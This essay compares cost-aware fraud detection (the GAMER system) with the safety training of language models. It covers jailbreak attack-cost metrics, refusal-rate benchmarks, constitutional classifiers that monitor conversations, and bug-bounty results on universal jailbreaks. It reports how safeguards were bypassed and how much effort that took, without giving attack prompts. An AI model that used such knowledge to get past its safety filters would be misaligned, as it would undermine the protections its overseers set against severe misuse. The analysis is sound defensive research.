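The comparison with adversarial training is also unfair, because GAMER can use other features when it ignores this one, and the adversarially trained detector in the example can't. With those other features, GAMER misses only 25% of frauds. If the adversarially trained detector had them too, it could learn to rely on them, as adversarially trained models usually do. The toy case is therefore a reasonable argument for randomising instead of masking, but a weak one for randomising instead of adversarial training.

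### How real fraudsters responded to prices

Nearly all the evidence on cost-aware attackers comes from simulations, so the most valuable part of the GAMER paper may be a few figures from the company that used it. Accounts about six months old sold for around $42 and new ones for $21, so account age has a market price. When account prices rose, more than 60% of the fraudsters gave up buying new accounts for fraud. After deployment, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%.

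These figures support the assumption behind gain-based budgets, but only weakly. Tan and colleagues don't report how much account prices had risen, and without a comparison group, the fall in attempts could have had other causes.

If attempts fall by 10–20%, the money lost could fall by much less, because the attempts that disappear first are probably the least profitable.

According to Tan and colleagues, regulatory data confirmed that some of the fraud also moved to other payment platforms once this one became more expensive to attack. Bier's model predicts this shift between the targets of a single defender, but here it happened between companies. The company that raised its defences still gained, but a regulator would need to count fraud on all the platforms before calling the result a success. The shift is also a warning for any bank that protects some payment types better than others,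 since fraudsters who will change platforms will presumably change payment types too.

### What the 67.5% compares

GAMER raised the F1 score by 67.5% on average over two months of real transactions. F1 combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that the detector flags, and is high only if both are. Tan and colleagues trained on transactions from October and November 2022 and tested on those up to late January 2023, a period that included a wave of attacks that doubled the company's loss rate.

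Their introduction mentions the 67.5% alongside the claim that GAMER beats adversarial training, but the comparison is with Completer, GAMER's own undefended half. The overall scores show a smaller gain:

| Type of model | Undefended | Best adversarial training | GAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.550 | 0.583 | 0.683 |
| LightGBM | 0.534 | Not tested | 0.666 |

GAMER's score is about 24% higher than the undefended TabNet's and 17% higher than the best adversarially trained TabNet's. The larger figure comes from a day-by-day comparison using LightGBM, where the overall gain was 24.7%. It may be an average of daily percentage gains. A few days when Completer scored very low could inflate such an average, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as a 200% gain.

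None of the baselines used gain-based budgets. All four adversarial training methods let every feature move by the same distance, about a fifth of a unit after scaling, regardless of what the change would cost or what the payment was worth. Tan and colleagues didn't test masking or the defence by Kireev and colleagues, whose work they cite. They also tested no hardened version of LightGBM because gradient-based methods don't suit trees, although Melo and colleagues had hardened LightGBM with a greedy search. GAMER may well be better than all of these, but the results don't establish that.

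One of their simulated tests helps separate the effect of knowing costs from the effect of dropping features. They compared GAMER with a version that used each feature half the time, regardless of its cost. Knowing the costs raised F1 by up to 16.43% on the card data that Kireev and colleagues used, but by at most 1.73% on a dataset of European card payments, so GAMER could do nearly as well there without any cost estimates.

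### What the defender has to know

GAMER needs a cost and a profit for every feature, which is at least as much information as gain-based training needs. At the payment company, security experts sorted 302 features into three groups by how hard they were to fake, then estimated the cost of faking one typical feature from each. They assumed a profit of $100 from a successful evasion and settled on costs of $81, $72.25 and $42.25. In simulations, cost errors of up to 300% lowered the average F1 by only 6.5%, so rough estimates may be good enough.

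The published probabilities for the three groups are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65, but a profit of $100 in the formula would give 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42. The published numbers are the square roots of these, which matches a different estimate of profit that the paper uses in its simulations. If faking one of the cheapest features were enough to win the full $100, it would cost the fraudster $42.25 and bring in $65 on average, so the fraudster would still have a reason to fake it.

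The field results are hard for outsiders to check. The paper doesn't name the company, calling it "the world's leading online payment enterprise", and the data stayed on the company's machines. Its risk department supplied the transactions, its experts estimated the costs, and the fraud labels came from users' complaints.

For a bank whose payments differ in value, GAMER's main weakness is that it uses the same $100 for every payment, so it gives a feature the same probability whether the payment is worth $25 or $2,000. Uniform training makes the same assumption. The formula would allow a separate probability for each payment. If faking the card type decides whether a payment gets through, and a card costs $20, the detector should use card type 80% of the time on a $25 payment, 10% on a $200 one and 1% on a $2,000 one, which for large payments is almost the same as masking.

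## Uneven harms in the safety training of language models

GAMER assumes the same $100 profit from every payment. Developers of language models often make a similar simplification when they train models to refuse dangerous requests. They mostly count a request for insults about a classmate the same as a request for help with a chemical weapon.

Refusal training typically pairs a harmful request with a refusal and lowers the model's loss on that refusal. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) takes 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and pairs them with eight short refusals in rotation. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses one kind of loss for all its harmful examples. As described, neither recipe gives more weight to requests whose answers would do more harm.

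Tests have the same problem. According to *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), the most common measure is the attack success rate, which for language models means the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. A single rate can hide large differences between types of harm. In figures from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 82.8% of harmful requests and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 79.4%, but Flash refused 97.8% of the requests about self-harm, compared with 92.2% for Pro. A developer who worried most about self-harm should therefore prefer Flash, despite its lower overall score.

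That paper suggests multiplying each category's failure rate by how common requests in that category are. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, this makes sexual content count about ten times as much as violence and extremism. The method gives a sensible estimate of what users will come across, but it gives almost no weight to a very rare request whose answer could help kill thousands of people.

### Computation as the attacker's cost

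Success rates also don't measure how much computation an attack takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure this in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens, or word fragments, takes about 2NL FLOPs, so a 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion. The total for an attack includes the FLOPs used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and a model that judges whether the answer is harmful.

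Let λ be the number of attempts the attacker can make on each request. The risk R(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ attempts, and C(λ) is the average computation spent per request by then. The main measure is the computation needed to reach a 50% risk:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda):R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\}$$

If the attack never gets that far, the value is infinite. A second measure, average efficiency, is the area under the curve of risk against computation, divided by the total computation. This gives an average risk, but the published values are in risk per trillion FLOPs, so they presumably involve a second division.

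Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with three automated attacks that use very different amounts of computation, measured here in trillions of FLOPs. They allowed up to ten attempts on each of 200 HarmBench requests. Four of the models are successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Cheapest attack, computation to 50% risk | Success in ten attempts | Most expensive attack, computation to 50% risk | Success in ten attempts |
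|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 9.2 | 100% | 59.3 | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 52.4 | 50% | Never reached | 31% |
| After training on preferences | 40.9 | 67% | 521.2 | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 90% | 503.6 | 54% |

The model was safest after the first stage of training, although developers normally release the version from the last.

Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret. When the target grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the most compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much computation. But each attempt runs the target model, so 14 times as many parameters can require up to 14 times as much computation per attempt, even if the larger model is just as easy to fool. The published totals also look too low. By the paper's own formula and text lengths, one evaluation by the judging model takes about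 29 trillion FLOPs, more than several of those totals.

Comparing kinds of harm within one model avoids the problem of model size. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is an open model with extra safety training. Reaching a 50% risk took about five times as much computation for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. The extra training even made attacks more efficient for cybercrime and illegal activities. The paper's text adds chemical and biological weapons to that list, but a caption adds misinformation instead, so the effect on weapons, the most important case, is unclear.

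Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this unevenness, since some kinds of harm have over three times as many examples as others. Weighting every example equally therefore doesn't even give each kind of harm equal emphasis.

Ehghaghi and colleagues treat equal protection across categories as the goal. If the argument about payments also applies here, protection should be strongest where the harm is worst. This model protects people better from insults than from hacking. The researchers acknowledge that they count all jailbreaks equally, and call for future work to weight them by severity and what the attacker gains.

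All these costs are tiny in dollar terms. The most expensive attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is 3 to 10 cents per request, and the cheaper attacks cost a cent at most. The fivefold difference comes from the cheapest attack, so it amounts to less than a cent, which is too little to deter anyone.

### Filters for the most severe harms

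Some developers have made attacks far harder for a few kinds of request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field.

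Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of topic, and a program translates and rephrases them for variety. Another step generates attacks to add to the training data, so the method is related to adversarial training. The classifier for answers then learns to predict, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer before it is finished.

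The training labels have only two values, harmful and harmless. The developer accounts for severity first when deciding which topics the constitution restricts, and later when deciding how suspicious a conversation must be before the classifier blocks it.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get an early version to answer ten questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real product.

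A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, stopped 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model's own safety training stopped 14%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

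*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The second evaluates each answer together with the question. The third adds a low-compute classifier that screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the fourth, the first check uses the chatbot's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
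|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using internal activity | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is beyond doubt, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The last rate comes from a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 in that many attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

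Even so, an attack on these filters costs far more than a few cents. The one serious jailbreak of the fourth system took 30 hours to find. At an assumed $100 an hour for a skilled person, that is $3,000.

### How this resembles gain-based protection

As with gain-based budgets, the protection is strongest where the developer thinks the stakes are highest. Anthropic also adjusts how cautious its filters are. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained filter cut these diversions by about 85% two months later. The announcement doesn't state how many dangerous questions the new filter misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety, or by how much.

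The biggest difference from adversarial training is that a weapons filter is a separate model, so it doesn't change the chatbot's parameters. Its drawbacks mainly affect people with honest questions near a restricted topic. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for chemistry.

A separate filter also protects only the conversations it monitors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering. Robustness trained into the model would have been present in those chats too.

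The developer judges severity by the harm to society rather than by the attacker's gain, so these filters are closer to the cost matrices of Zhang and Evans than to gain-based budgets. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that comes closer to including both the attacker's gain and the cost of evasion. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works for, which together resemble the gain. It also scores how easily someone could obtain the technique and turn it into a working attack, which resembles a low evasion cost. The sum of these scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

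Such a gain can disappear quickly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it. Today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

People can also disagree about how severe the same jailbreak is. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon and other companies got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and how the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

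### Does anyone weight training by severity?

No published method from 2025 or 2026 appears to multiply a training request's loss by the harm a successful attack would do, though a few come close.

The closest is a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, reward each answer during training with

$$r=h\times s$$

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. A helpful answer with a minor violation might score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In their tests, this approach made the remaining unsafe answers less severe than refusal training did. But any severe or definite violation gets a safety score of zero, so clear instructions for a petty crime and for a biological weapon earn the same reward. The score grades how badly an answer breaks the rules, and doesn't make the model train harder on the requests that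 matter most.

Other methods adjust training for different reasons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, vary the strength of training according to how well the model understands the preferred and rejected answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a graded harmfulness score to choose pairs of answers for training. Cunningham and colleagues weight the tokens within a conversation by how strongly the filter suspects harm. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, combine severity with the likelihood that someone carries out the harm, estimated from the cost of doing so, but they propose this for testing models, not training them.

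Severity weights would again let a few examples dominate training. Suppose a developer had equal numbers of requests at five levels of severity and gave each level five times the weight of the one below. The top level would then get 80% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would fall to 30% of the actual number of requests. A separate filter for the top level avoids this, which may be one reason developers prefer it.

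### Where the analogy breaks down

A bank can estimate an attacker's profit by subtracting the $20 price of a card from a $2,000 payment. A language model developer has no comparable figure for what an attacker would pay for help with a weapon, and someone who wants to kill many people may be willing to spend everything they have. The developer can use a severity scale to decide which requests need the most protection, but not to work out how much protection would make an attack pointless.

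In fraud, the thief's gain is roughly the bank's loss, so one number can set both the attack budget and the loss weight. With dangerous information, the attacker's gain and the harm to others can differ greatly. An attacker might gain very little from an answer that harms thousands of people, or a great deal from one that harms nobody. The developer would need to estimate the attacker's gain to set the budget and the harm to others to set the weight.

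Jailbreaks are also reusable. A fraudster has to get each payment through, but a jailbreak that takes $3,000 of expert time and works on 1,000 requests costs only $3 per request. If J is the set of requests it unlocks, the attack is worthwhile when

$$c<\sum_{i\in J}g_i$$

Protecting each request according to what an attacker would gain from it is therefore not enough. The developer also has to make universal jailbreaks hard to develop or stop them quickly once they appear, though stopping them can't take back an answer that someone has already copied and passed on.

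Finally, the value of one answer can depend on the others. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of many steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps all needed detailed answers, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak could unlock all of them together.

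A series of questions can add up to a harmful project even though each looks like ordinary coursework. A budget based on the gain from any one question would be close to zero. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, which suits this problem better than setting a weight or budget for a single request.
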